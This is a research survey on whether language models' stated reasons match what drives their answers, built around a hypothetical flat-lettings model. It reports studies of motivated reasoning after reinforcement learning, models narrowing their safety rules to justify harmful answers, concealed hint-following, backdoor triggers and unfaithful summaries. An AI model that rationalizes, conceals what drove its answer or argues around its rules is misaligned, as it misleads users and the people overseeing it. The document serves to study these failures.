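These experiments show that a model can give a reason for an answer even if that reason played no part in choosing it. DeepSeek-V3 could argue for a reply it had rejected, and Claude could explain a word it had not chosen. A fine-tuned model can also argue for whatever answer is in its context. So if the lettings model gives a sensible reason for choosing Flat B, the reason's plausibility is very weak evidence that it led to the choice.

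These experiments are less useful for estimating how often a fine-tuned model's reasons will be false. When Wu credits a model with a choice it didn't make, the model has no true reason to give for it. When Lindsey prefills "bread", nothing in the weights made Claude favour the word. The lettings model, however, does prefer low ceilings, so it has something true to report, and the shopping experiments showed that some models trained only on choices can report their preferences. Swaps and injections may therefore make fine-tuned models look worse at explaining themselves than they are.

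Training could also make explanations worse in ways that these experiments would not show. Removing a steering vector restores the original model, including its ability to explain things. Fine-tuning changes the weights that also produce the explanation. It can leave a model unable to discuss its subject clearly, as happened to Ryd's chess models, or teach it a new habit of explanation that has little to do with the new answers.

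The high rate of incoherent reasoning in Cox's experiment probably doesn't carry over to fine-tuned models either. Strong steering can push activations well outside the model's normal range, and the later layers were not trained to handle such activations. Lindsey similarly warns that concept injection puts models in an unnatural situation. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights gradually, on examples that the model has to process successfully, so it is less likely to cause such a breakdown unless it goes on too long or uses very narrow data.

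However, steering can sometimes do much of what fine-tuning does. Bozoukov and colleagues trained a single steering vector to make a model choose risky options, and the model then described itself as risk-seeking. Cox's vectors, by contrast, often led to confused arguments. One difference is that Bozoukov and colleagues trained their vector on many examples of a consistent tendency, while Cox subtracted two averages. Another is that Bozoukov's model described a general tendency, whereas Cox's models had to justify particular wrong answers.

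To separate these possibilities, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to choose flats with low ceilings, and steer another copy until it chose the same flats about as often. They would then ask both copies about the same choices, leaving the steering on for some questions and removing it for others. If only the fine-tuned copy mentioned the ceilings, fine-tuning would have given it something that steering did not. If both copies praised the quiet street, that false reason would more likely come from how the original model talks about flats than from anything learned in fine-tuning.

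## Reasoning written before the answer, after reinforcement learning

Most of the false reasons described so far were written after the answer, so they could not have caused it. A reasoning model writes its reasons first, so they could be what led to the answer. Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer, but this training can still change the reasoning a great deal.

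Suppose the lettings website lets its model reason before choosing, and rewards it for choosing the flat with lower ceilings. Before this training, 80% of the model's reasoning says that high ceilings feel spacious, and it then picks the low-ceilinged flat 2% of the time. The other 20% says that low ceilings make a flat cheaper to heat, and it then picks that flat 42% of the time. In the idealized form of reinforcement learning described earlier, the reward multiplies every reply that ends in the low-ceilinged flat by the same amount. Going from 10% to 95% low-ceilinged choices changes the replies like this:

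| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Heating argument, low ceilings chosen | 8.4% | 79.8% |
| Heating argument, high ceilings chosen | 11.6% | 0.6% |
| Space argument, low ceilings chosen | 1.6% | 15.2% |
| Space argument, high ceilings chosen | 78.4% | 4.4% |

The heating argument grows from a fifth of the reasoning to four-fifths. Training rewarded the choice that this argument tended to lead to, not the argument itself.

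*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning towards a conclusion already favoured, stressing what supports it and playing down the rest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to models trained to please simulated users. One of these models told a chef who had survived an overdose that a little heroin was fine before a food critic's visit. The researchers gave their models a private scratchpad and found the reasoning "greatly distorted towards justifying actions" that training had rewarded. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for reasoning that defends an answer hinted at in the prompt but doesn't mention the hint.

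### Principles that oppose the training

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, for one tendency, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. They did this in five settings.

| What earned the reward | What the principles asked for |
|---|---|
| Recommending the safer option | The highest possible payoff, whatever the risk |
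| Recommending the riskier option | Guaranteed, predictable results |
| Recommending the later benefit | The quickest benefit |
| Recommending the immediate benefit | The greatest long-term benefit |
| Complying with harmful requests | Helpfulness without harm |

For each training question, the model wrote 16 replies, each with reasoning followed by an answer. In the first four settings, a reply scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. For harmful requests, another copy of the same model played a user who wanted compliance and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The principles appeared only in the later tests, so training never rewarded the model for arguing against them.

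Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and wrote more justifications for their behavior. When asked how to buy illegal drugs without getting caught, a model trained for one round reasoned that the request was harmful and planned to describe the dangers of drug use. After four rounds, it reasoned that the request "does not explicitly promote hate or harm towards any individual or group" and planned to describe ways to buy the drugs.

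In another question, a samurai could have a fine sword now or a legendary one in a year. The principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but training had rewarded choosing immediate benefits. The model chose the sword available now, arguing that the legendary one might disappoint and that "I may not even need it in a year".

The two settings about risk give the clearest evidence that training set the direction of the argument. Both models started from the same original model and answered the same kind of question. The model rewarded for caution argued for the safer option and the model rewarded for risk argued for the riskier one, even when the principles favoured the opposite choice, so the merits of the options can't explain both results.

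This can happen even when a model hasn't practised reasoning during training. Howe and Carroll note that Williams and colleagues' earlier models were not reasoning models. They also credit Chua and colleagues with first showing that fine-tuning on harmful example answers can distort the reasoning a model writes later.

### Grading the reasoning from 1 to 5

To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll had another language model read the principles, the question and the reply, and rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (not at all genuine). The rating model's instructions listed truthfulness, logic and use of the principles as possible signs of genuine reasoning. Lies, jumps in logic and ignoring the principles counted against the reasoning.

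One author also rated 50 examples. The judge gave the same score on 27 and came within one point on 46 (92%). Two raters scoring at random would come within one point about half the time, so this is good agreement. However, one point is a considerable difference on a scale this short. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.802.

The scale doesn't measure motivation directly. A model that ignored its principles without arguing for anything would get a bad score, so part of the rise may reflect disobedience. A judge can also recognize a bad argument without knowing whether the conclusion came first. The comparison between the two risk settings is better evidence of whether it did. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across training runs.

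Motivated reasoning can also persuade a weak reader that a wrong answer is right.

### Whether the prompt asked for excuses

In the four settings about choices, the prompt required the model to start with its preferred option and then explain how each principle supported it. If any principles seemed to conflict with that option, the model had to explain how the option "actually fulfills them". A model that follows these instructions will produce a justification however it was trained, so some of the justification measured in the experiment may have come from the prompt.

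Howe and Carroll responded with a second version of the prompt, which left out the model's wishes and asked it to apply the principles strictly. For the principles that favoured risk, the prompt also told the model to recommend the option with the higher payoff. The models followed the principles more often with this prompt, but in most settings they still did so less as training went on, and they still produced reasons for ignoring them.

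This answers much of the objection. The original prompt also stayed the same throughout training, so it can't by itself explain why the models changed from round to round. In the setting with harmful requests, the models weren't asked what they wanted, yet they still produced motivated reasoning. But the plots for the second version show how often the models obeyed, not how genuine their reasoning was, so the original prompt could still have made the self-justification look more extreme.

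### Motivated reasoning can be faithful

Howe and Carroll distinguish between unfaithful explanations and slanted reasoning. An explanation is unfaithful when it doesn't state the model's actual reasoning. A model whose reasoning is slanted toward a preferred conclusion may still report that reasoning accurately.

The lettings model could do the second. In the invented figures, it picks the low-ceilinged flat 99% of the time after writing the heating argument and 78% of the time after writing the space argument. The heating argument therefore contributes to the choice, and a user who reads it learns something true about how the model chose. But the reasoning never mentions the reward, which explains why the model now writes the heating argument four times as often as before and why it usually picks low ceilings even after praising high ones.

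The difference matters when a user tries to change the model's answer. Suppose the user points out that Flat B, despite its low ceilings, has thin walls and costs more to heat. If heating costs were the only reason for choosing Flat B, the model should switch to Flat A. A model with a trained preference for low ceilings may instead give another argument for Flat B, such as the ease of changing a light bulb. Each argument might have contributed to that particular answer, but the ceiling heights would be a better guide to the model's next choice.

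Motivated reasoning can also be unfaithful. Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's answer before it had written any reasoning, and in such cases the reasoning may contribute little to the answer. The scores from 1 to 5 can't distinguish a bad argument that led to the answer from one that merely accompanied it, because the same argument could appear in both cases.

Howe and Carroll also wonder whether behavioural self-knowledge could help. Some models can report that they take risks, so a model might also be able to report that its reasoning is biased towards taking them. They leave this for future work.

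### Rules that a model has already learned

Howe and Carroll first introduced the principles to their models in the prompt. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) instead trained gpt-oss-20b, the larger of the two models in Ryd's experiments, to follow a set of rules, then rewarded it for breaking one of them.

The researchers first gave the model a character with five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. One version of the rules included no reasons. In another, the rules applied because the model's constitution assigned them, and in a third, the other four rules followed from loyalty to America. The researchers trained the model on documents describing an assistant with this character, then on example answers with reasoning that cited the relevant rules, and finally with reinforcement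 learning.

To check the preferences, the researchers asked the models to choose between two cheeses or two companies, then asked why. The explanations matched the training. The second model usually cited its constitution, and the third cited benefits to America. This shows that training can supply a reason along with a preference. It doesn't show that the reason produces the choice, because the final stage of training had rewarded these two models for giving those reasons when asked.

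The model whose rules came without reasons mostly gave other kinds of reasons. When asked why it had recommended Monterey Jack, it said the cheese was mild and "melts beautifully". Under its rules, it was supposed to describe taste without using it to justify a preference, and its training had put Monterey Jack on the list without giving a reason. The reply looks like a very natural confabulation.

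Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems, while still training them to refuse the same requests in plain language. The judges saw only the final answers under every reward. For comparison, the researchers gave the same training to gpt-oss-20b without the new character. They tested all the models on 313 new requests, also reworded as mathematics.

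| Measure | gpt-oss-20b | Models with the trained character |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered harmfully before this training | 8% | At most 1.4% |
| After 60 steps | 82% | 60% |
| After 120 steps | 92% | 85–91% |
| Harmful answers after reasoning that the rules did not apply | 34% | 92% |
| Harmful answers after reasoning that called the request harmful or asked whether to answer | 24% | About 86% |

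The last two rows describe the models after 120 steps. Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelled the reasoning without seeing the answers. It counted a model as arguing that the rules did not apply if, for example, the model concluded that no rule covered the request or that a hypothetical question was acceptable. Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 250 of the answers, and its labels agreed closely with the first set (kappa 0.88).

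The models with the trained character typically interpreted the rule against harm so narrowly that the request didn't break it. One wrote that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Another, asked about using stolen credit card details, wrote that this was a "non-lethal crime". The original model, gpt-oss-20b, often gave no justification and seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimization problem.

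### A habit of citing rules

Character training probably explains much of this difference. It had taught the models to discuss their rules before answering. Later training changed which answers were rewarded but did not score the discussion. The models still discussed their rules but reached the opposite conclusion. gpt-oss-20b had less of this habit, so it had less need to argue against its rules.

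However, the habit of mentioning rules is only part of the explanation. When models gave harmful answers after reasoning that the request was harmful or considering whether to answer, those with the trained character narrowed the rule in about 72% of cases, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-20b. Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the models argue around their rules rather than forget them. They cite a similar result from Colognese and Ward, who found more motivated reasoning in models with an anti-cheating character once those models had learned to cheat.

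The reasons the models had learned for their rules made little difference to their excuses. The model loyal to America talked about American industry when asked about cheese, but it narrowed its rule against harm about as often as the others. When it answered a harmful request, it argued, as they did, that the request wasn't really harmful.

The rule may not have mattered much either. Khursheed and colleagues trained one model on the same character without the rule against harm. Before the later training, it gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the reworded requests, as did the models with the rule. After 60 steps, it gave them to 59%, compared with 55–64% for the models with the rule. So when a model reasons that it may answer because its rule doesn't cover small weapons, the rule was probably not the main thing that had kept it from answering. The original model's safety training may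 have been, since gpt-oss-20b already refused all the plainly worded requests.

### Changing how the reasoning begins

The reasoning still had some influence on the answers. After 60 training steps, Khursheed and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning with a sentence that began either to check the request against the constitution or to restate the problem. The two openings led to different outcomes in 677 of 3,458 request-model pairs. In 524 of those 677, the model refused after the opening about the constitution and answered after the other one.

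The written reasoning seems to play a real but limited part in producing these answers. Its first sentence changed the answers more consistently in one direction than we would expect if the reasoning had no effect. But in about 80% of the pairs the outcome stayed the same, and most of the effect of the training remained.

In a further experiment with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers put a paragraph before harmful requests instead of rewording them as mathematics. In this paragraph, the user claimed to be one of the model's graders and to give low scores to cautious answers. By the end of training, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and to fewer than 1% without it. Before 94% of the harmful answers, its reasoning gave the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply.

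This reason is close to the truth. Removing the paragraph almost always changed the answer, and the behaviour carried over more to a paraphrase than to versions in which the user denied being a grader. The researchers trained only one model this way, but its reasoning named what made it answer, whereas the same original model often gave no reason when the cue was mathematical wording. A model can easily say that a grader wants full answers, but it is much harder to explain why variables and constraints should make a request acceptable.

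## The same model before and after training

A model usually gives more sensible reasons before fine-tuning than after, but the answers it is explaining are also more sensible. Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at explaining itself, or it may only have given the model answers that are hard to defend.

### Two models and two answers

An experimenter can separate these possibilities by asking both models to explain both answers. Suppose that, of the two flats with the same size and rent, the original model picks Flat A, which has the high ceilings, and the lettings model picks Flat B. The experimenter first asks each model to explain its own choice, then prefills the other model's choice and asks it to explain that.

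| | Asked why it chose Flat A | Asked why it chose Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Its own choice | Prefilled |
| Fine-tuned model | Prefilled | Its own choice |

The weights are the same across a row, so any difference there comes from how hard each answer is to explain. Any difference within a column comes from the change in weights, since the answer is the same. Informal comparisons usually compare the original model's reason for Flat A with the fine-tuned model's reason for Flat B, which changes both the weights and the answer.

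Suppose a grader finds 90% of the original model's explanations of its own choice sensible, but only 40% of the fine-tuned model's. These invented figures show how little that would settle:

| What training did | Original, Flat A | Original, Flat B | Fine-tuned, Flat A | Fine-tuned, Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced an answer that is hard to defend | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Damaged all explanations | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
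| Damaged only explanations of the new answer | 90% | 90% | 90% | 40% |

Prefilling "Flat B" is fair to the original model, because the model would be explaining the same text with the same weights if the experimenter waited until it happened to pick Flat B itself. The model might call the choice a mistake, so the grader would need a category for that.

A sensible explanation may still be unfaithful, so the experimenter should also count how often each model mentions the ceilings. If the fine-tuned model mentions them more often than the original when both explain the choice of Flat B, training has probably taught it something about its reason for that choice.

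No published study seems to fill all four cells for the same question.

### The word that made reviews positive

The closest attempt is by Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to label film reviews as positive or negative, and built in a *backdoor*, which is a trained response to a particular trigger. Of the 550 training reviews, 50 had the word "random" added at the end and were labelled positive regardless of their content. The fine-tuned model labelled 97% of ordinary reviews correctly, and labelled reviews with the trigger as positive at least 95% of the time.

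The researchers got explanations by having the model continue a sentence that began "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because" or "negative because". GPT-4o rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Average quality of explanations | Ordinary reviews | Reviews ending in "random" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.82 | 3.30 |
| Fine-tuned model | 4.09 | 1.96 |

The fine-tuned model explained ordinary reviews slightly better than the original did, so this training had not damaged its general ability to explain. The score of 1.96 is harder to interpret because Ge and colleagues do not specify which label the original model had to explain when a review ended in "random". If it also had to explain "positive", the change in weights accounts for most of the fine-tuned model's low score. If it explained its own label, which would usually be the right one, it never had to justify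 an odd answer, and any model might score about 2 when justifying a "positive" label for a terrible review.

Some explanations also get lower ratings because they are faithful. One review ended "this was god awful. random", and the fine-tuned model explained that the reviewer used words like "random" to suggest enjoyment. It wrote of another review that "random" is "a fun word!" Both are poor readings of the reviews, but the word did cause the label. About 17% of explanations for reviews with a trigger named it as the cause.

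That 17% may not reflect self-knowledge. "Random" is a conspicuous word at the end of a review, so the original model might also cite it if asked to defend the answer "positive". Only the missing cell could show how often it would do so.

### One model at four stages of training

Other studies follow a single model through its training and let its answers change along the way. OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released copies from successive stages. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot compared four of them:

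- the pretrained model
- the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example replies
- the model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one
- the model after reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check

Dhoot gave each version 100 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, with a wrong answer planted in a block of data above the question. The model could usually answer these questions without this hint. Another model judged whether each reply followed the hint and, if so, whether the reasoning concealed the hint's influence.

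| Stage | Followed the hint | Concealed it when following | Common reasoning in these replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | About 10% | Highest | Repeats the question at great length |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nearly twice as often | 43%, the lowest | Finds the right answer, points out the mismatch, then gives in |
| DPO | Slightly less often | Over 50% | Reinterprets the question or alters the arithmetic |
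| Reinforcement learning | Least often | About the same as after DPO | Cites other planted data, such as a success rate |

The pretrained model's concealment score barely measures honesty. In 85% of these replies the model rambled, sometimes for tens of thousands of characters, and in the rest it wrote no reasoning or put the reasoning after the answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports that pretrained models always need example explanations to produce coherent ones. In any comparison that starts from a pretrained model, a formatting problem can therefore look like a problem with self-knowledge.

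After supervised fine-tuning, the model openly disagreed with the hint before following it in about half of the replies that followed it. After DPO, the model would drop a minus sign or change a constant until its working led to the planted answer. A user could tell from an open disagreement that the hint was responsible for the answer, but the altered working looks like an ordinary mistake.

The sizes of these changes are less certain than their order. Dhoot calls the declines in hint-following after DPO and after reinforcement learning marginal, yet together they supposedly lower the rate from nearly 20% to below 10%. Dhoot also argues that reasoning made the DPO model more likely to accept the hint, but the increase was only 0.02 and not significant. The concealment rate covers only replies that followed the hint, so each stage's rate comes from a different set of replies. A smaller test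 on another set of questions gave a similar pattern.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable change in summaries of documents that made false or offensive claims. A faithful summary would report such a claim as written. On safety and social topics, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, another open model, wrote faithful summaries 90.9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning but only 36.3% of the time after DPO. The share of summaries that reversed the claim without indicating the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

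They suggest that faithful summaries of harmful claims were marked as the worse replies in the preference data. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate run without safety data, DPO still added 11.5 percentage points to the gap in faithfulness between summaries of claims the model agreed with and summaries of claims it didn't. These models were summarizing someone else's text rather than explaining their own answers, but DPO again made them more likely to hide what they had done.

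### Better explanations on ordinary questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also tested OLMo 3 and found its explanations improving. They asked other models to predict how it would answer a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of its first answer. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

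(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This figure generally rose through post-training and reached 34.3% for the largest reasoning model after its final round of reinforcement learning. It fell once, when the developers trained a model on ordinary assistant replies after training it on written reasoning. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), an earlier study that used a different method, also reported higher average faithfulness scores for assistants than for their pretrained versions.

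These findings are compatible with Dhoot's. Mayne and colleagues asked about subjects such as heart disease and income and planted no hints, so the model had no copied answer to disclose. After training, a model's explanations could be more accurate about how it weighs a patient's age but less accurate about whether it copied an answer.

The lettings website, however, starts from a finished assistant, and further training on a narrow task may have a different effect. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that paraphrasing Llama 3 8B Instruct's reasoning generally changed its answers less often after the model was fine-tuned on medical or common-sense questions. This suggests that the answers depended less on the reasoning. The same kind of training had little effect on GPT-4.

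### Flaws that come with other damage

Researchers sometimes train a flaw into a model to study it, and call the result a *model organism*. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, compares three collections of these models with the same models before that training. Models in the first collection play characters, such as a poetic one. Those in the second, AuditBench, have hidden flaws such as excessive flattery. Those in the third became broadly harmful after training on narrow harmful data.

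Most of these models scored lower than their originals on a measure of how coherent their preferences were. They were also considerably worse at following instructions, even when they did nearly as well as before on a standard knowledge test. A developer who ran only the knowledge test could easily miss these declines.

Training also damaged the reasoning of an AuditBench model that was taught to defer to users. The model used its reasoning block correctly 100% of the time before training, but only 56% of the time afterwards. It sometimes skipped the block and sometimes filled it with junk, including the Chinese for "law enforcement". When the researchers forced it to open a reasoning block, it still seemed able to reason usefully.

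Several AuditBench models also recited their training documents, many of which described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When asked "What inspired the author to write this book?", the flattery model said it was PRISM-4's way of communicating. Of 18,584 replies, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer.

Damage like this could make explanations incoherent even if the model had as much access to its reasons as before. If its preferences are unstable, it may choose Flat B and then argue for Flat A. If it follows instructions poorly, it may ignore the question "why?". If it repeats a fragment of a training document, the fragment would look like an irrelevant reason. Asking the model about somebody else's choice would help to distinguish such damage from a lack of self-knowledge, as with Ryd's chess models.

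Recited documents can also make a model's self-knowledge look better than it is. Arcadia Alignment examined 300 of the replies that mentioned the fictional names and judged 41% to be unrelated to the prompt. In about half of those, the model stated its own hidden flaw as if it were documented fact, which an auditor could mistake for self-knowledge.

The title probably overstates the damage. One of AuditBench's developers commented that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new format with no reasoning tags, which probably explains the broken blocks. Another commenter pointed out that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well, but thought the loss of coherent preferences might be real. Ge's model also shows that a trained flaw doesn't have to spoil a model's other explanations.

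### What a model represents and what it reports

Training can also change what a model reports without removing the information it needs to report correctly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this by asking six pretrained models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. It also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to make the same judgment from the models' activations.

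The probes separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often rated the human texts as more AI-like. Laubrock measured the answers with a standard score for sensitivity:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that the model rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, and z converts that chance into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34, which would reduce the AUC of a model that was guessing from 50% to about 40%.

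Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models used this information in their answers only after post-training.

Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The resulting model judged newspaper and textbook passages better, but its judgments of chat messages were reversed. So even correct examples can teach a model to misreport what it represents in other situations. If reports about a model's own reasons work in a similar way, a small amount of training could make the lettings model report no preference for low ceilings while still choosing on that basis. This is only an analogy, because Laubrock's models were judging texts.

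Post-training can also make models more confident in their wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of pretrained and post-trained models 22,267 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers whose tokens the model gave an average probability of at least 95%. The post-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as their pretrained versions. In Qwen3 8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768.

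In Huang and colleagues' test of three models, removing the chat format eliminated about half of the confident errors that post-training added in Mistral 7B, two-thirds in Qwen3 8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. The format therefore had a larger effect than they suggest when they attribute most of the increase to the changed weights. Even without the chat format, the post-trained models made at least four times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones.

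When Huang and colleagues sampled the confident errors again, 68.4% of them recurred as the same false answer. A false reason could be just as persistent, which matters to anyone who asks a model for its reasons ten times and trusts the one it repeats.

### The assistant notices more

Post-training can also improve self-reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes concept-injection tests on open models. The pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The post-trained version missed many injections but made no false reports.

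In OLMo 3.1 32B, this ability first appeared after DPO, the same stage at which Dhoot saw concealment rise. The researchers could produce it by training the earlier model on pairs of replies, but not by training it on the better replies alone. When they reversed the pairs, so that the worse reply was treated as the better one, the model more often reported injections that hadn't happened.

The model was most reliable when it answered as the assistant in its normal chat format. With the roles reversed or removed, it detected fewer injections but still made no false reports. It began to confabulate when it had to write a story about an AI or continue a conversation between two characters, Alice and Bob. Fine-tuning that moves a model away from its assistant character, as the bird names did, might therefore weaken its ability to detect what is happening inside it, though nobody seems to have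 tested this.

Training models to refuse requests also seems to hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that anything unusual is happening inside it may partly be a learned habit.

### Better explanations or easier answers

The original model probably does better mostly because its answers are easier to explain. In Ge's study, the fine-tuned model did at least as well as the original on ordinary reviews and failed only when the trigger had given it a strange label. The exceptions are models that training damaged more broadly, such as Ryd's chess models.

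Another result from Mayne and colleagues helps explain why ordinary answers are so much easier. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the improvement in predictions fell only from 35.9% to 31.5%, and for Gemma 3 models from 28.6% to 27.8%. Across the five model families, the replacement explanations improved predictions 84% to 97% as much as the models' own.

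Models had a small advantage in explaining their own answers, but their explanations were useful mostly because of common knowledge about why anyone would give those answers. An original model that prefers high ceilings can draw on the same common knowledge. Hardly anyone picks a flat for its low ceilings, so the lettings model has to explain its preference for them using whatever information it has about itself.

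The fine-tuned model can do better on that narrower test. In the shopping experiments, the fine-tuned models could partly report their new preferences, while the original models could report almost nothing about them. But training doesn't always explain a correct report, since Ryd's original models guessed the addition rule about as often as the trained ones stated it.

Mayne's swap could measure what training adds. Researchers would ask the original and the fine-tuned model to explain the same choice of Flat B, then test which explanation better predicts the fine-tuned model's next choices. If the original model's explanation predicted those choices just as well, the fine-tuned model would have no special knowledge of why it chose the flat.

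## Testing stated reasons against behaviour

A stated reason implies something about how a model would answer if the facts were different. If the lettings model chose Flat B for its quiet street, it should choose the same flat less often if it were on a busy road. Researchers can check this without knowing how the model was trained. In a *counterfactual test*, they change the factor the explanation names, ask again, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

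### Raising the ceiling

Suppose a researcher knows nothing about the 2,000 training examples. The model has picked Flat B, on Alder Lane with 2.2-metre ceilings, over Flat A, on Mill Road with 2.7-metre ceilings, and has said that Alder Lane is quieter. The researcher changes one detail of the listing at a time and puts each version to the model 30 times in fresh conversations. Some invented results:

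| Change to the listing | If the street is the reason | If low ceilings are the reason | Flat B chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 29 of 30 |
| Flat B's ceilings raised to 3 metres | Still Flat B | Flat A | 2 of 30 |
| Streets swapped | Flat A | Still Flat B | 28 of 30 |

The street explanation fails both tests, while ceiling height passes them. An explanation can also name the right feature but get the direction of its effect wrong. The reply "Flat B has higher ceilings" implies that raising those ceilings would make Flat B more attractive, but raising them makes it less attractive.

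A badly chosen edit can give the wrong result. If the researcher raises Flat B's ceilings only to 2.5 metres, they will still be the lower ones, so the model will probably still choose Flat B, and the researcher might conclude that ceilings don't matter. The probability of choosing Flat B might have fallen, though. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) introduced a test that counts such shifts as well as changes of answer. An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. If the listing calls Flat B a snug attic, 3-metre ceilings contradict the description, and the model may respond to the contradiction. A model that prefers both low ceilings and low rents might also keep choosing a cheap flat after its ceilings go up, because the low rent is enough.

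A model's replies can also vary by chance. If something happens half the time, its rate measured over 30 replies has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With only one reply before the edit and one after, a change may be due to chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore warn against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

Researchers can also ask the model to propose the edit. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models to edit an input so that their answer would change. The edits typically worked, but a successful edit can still be uninformative. For example, raising Flat B's ceilings to 10 metres would change the lettings model's choice without showing that the choice changes at 2.7 metres.

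*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied checks of this kind to explanations in fixed formats and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task. It found no reason to trust free-form explanations more, and these checks can't evaluate them.

### How much an explanation helps a reader

Testing one factor at a time is awkward when an explanation mentions several. The method that Mayne and colleagues used on OLMo 3 avoids this by measuring how much the whole explanation helps a reader predict further answers. They also applied it to 18 other models, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Five predictor models then tried to predict the model's answer to a similar case from the same dataset, one that differed in at most two features.

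*Normalized simulatability gain* measures how much explanations improve predictors' accuracy, as a share of the largest improvement possible. For Qwen 3 32B, predictors were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them, a gain of about 10 points out of a possible 29, or 35.6%. A score of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

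| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong despite the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

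Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score, so size seems to matter only up to a point.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 6% to 15% of cases. That label is a little strong, because the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too, which would make it unhelpful rather than misleading.

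Some explanations were clearly misleading. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model violated that principle by choosing to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. The gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made its moral choices harder for a reader to predict.

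Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the shortfall, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that varies from run to run. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models' answers repeatedly and estimated that the best possible score was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored far lower.

The measure can also score honest explanations too low. Asked to choose between two outcomes that each killed five people, GPT-5.2 wrote, "I select Case 1 arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but it gives a predictor almost no useful information.

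For the commercial models, explanations improved predictions more when the model expressed high confidence. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved predictions by 16.8 points when its confidence was high and by 8.9 points when it was medium. Across all the models, however, confidence did not predict whether the answer was correct.

### Whether another model's explanation would do

In the earlier comparison, a model's own explanation was only slightly more useful than one from an unrelated model. One case shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee more education and a longer time in the job, the models gave different answers.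 All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

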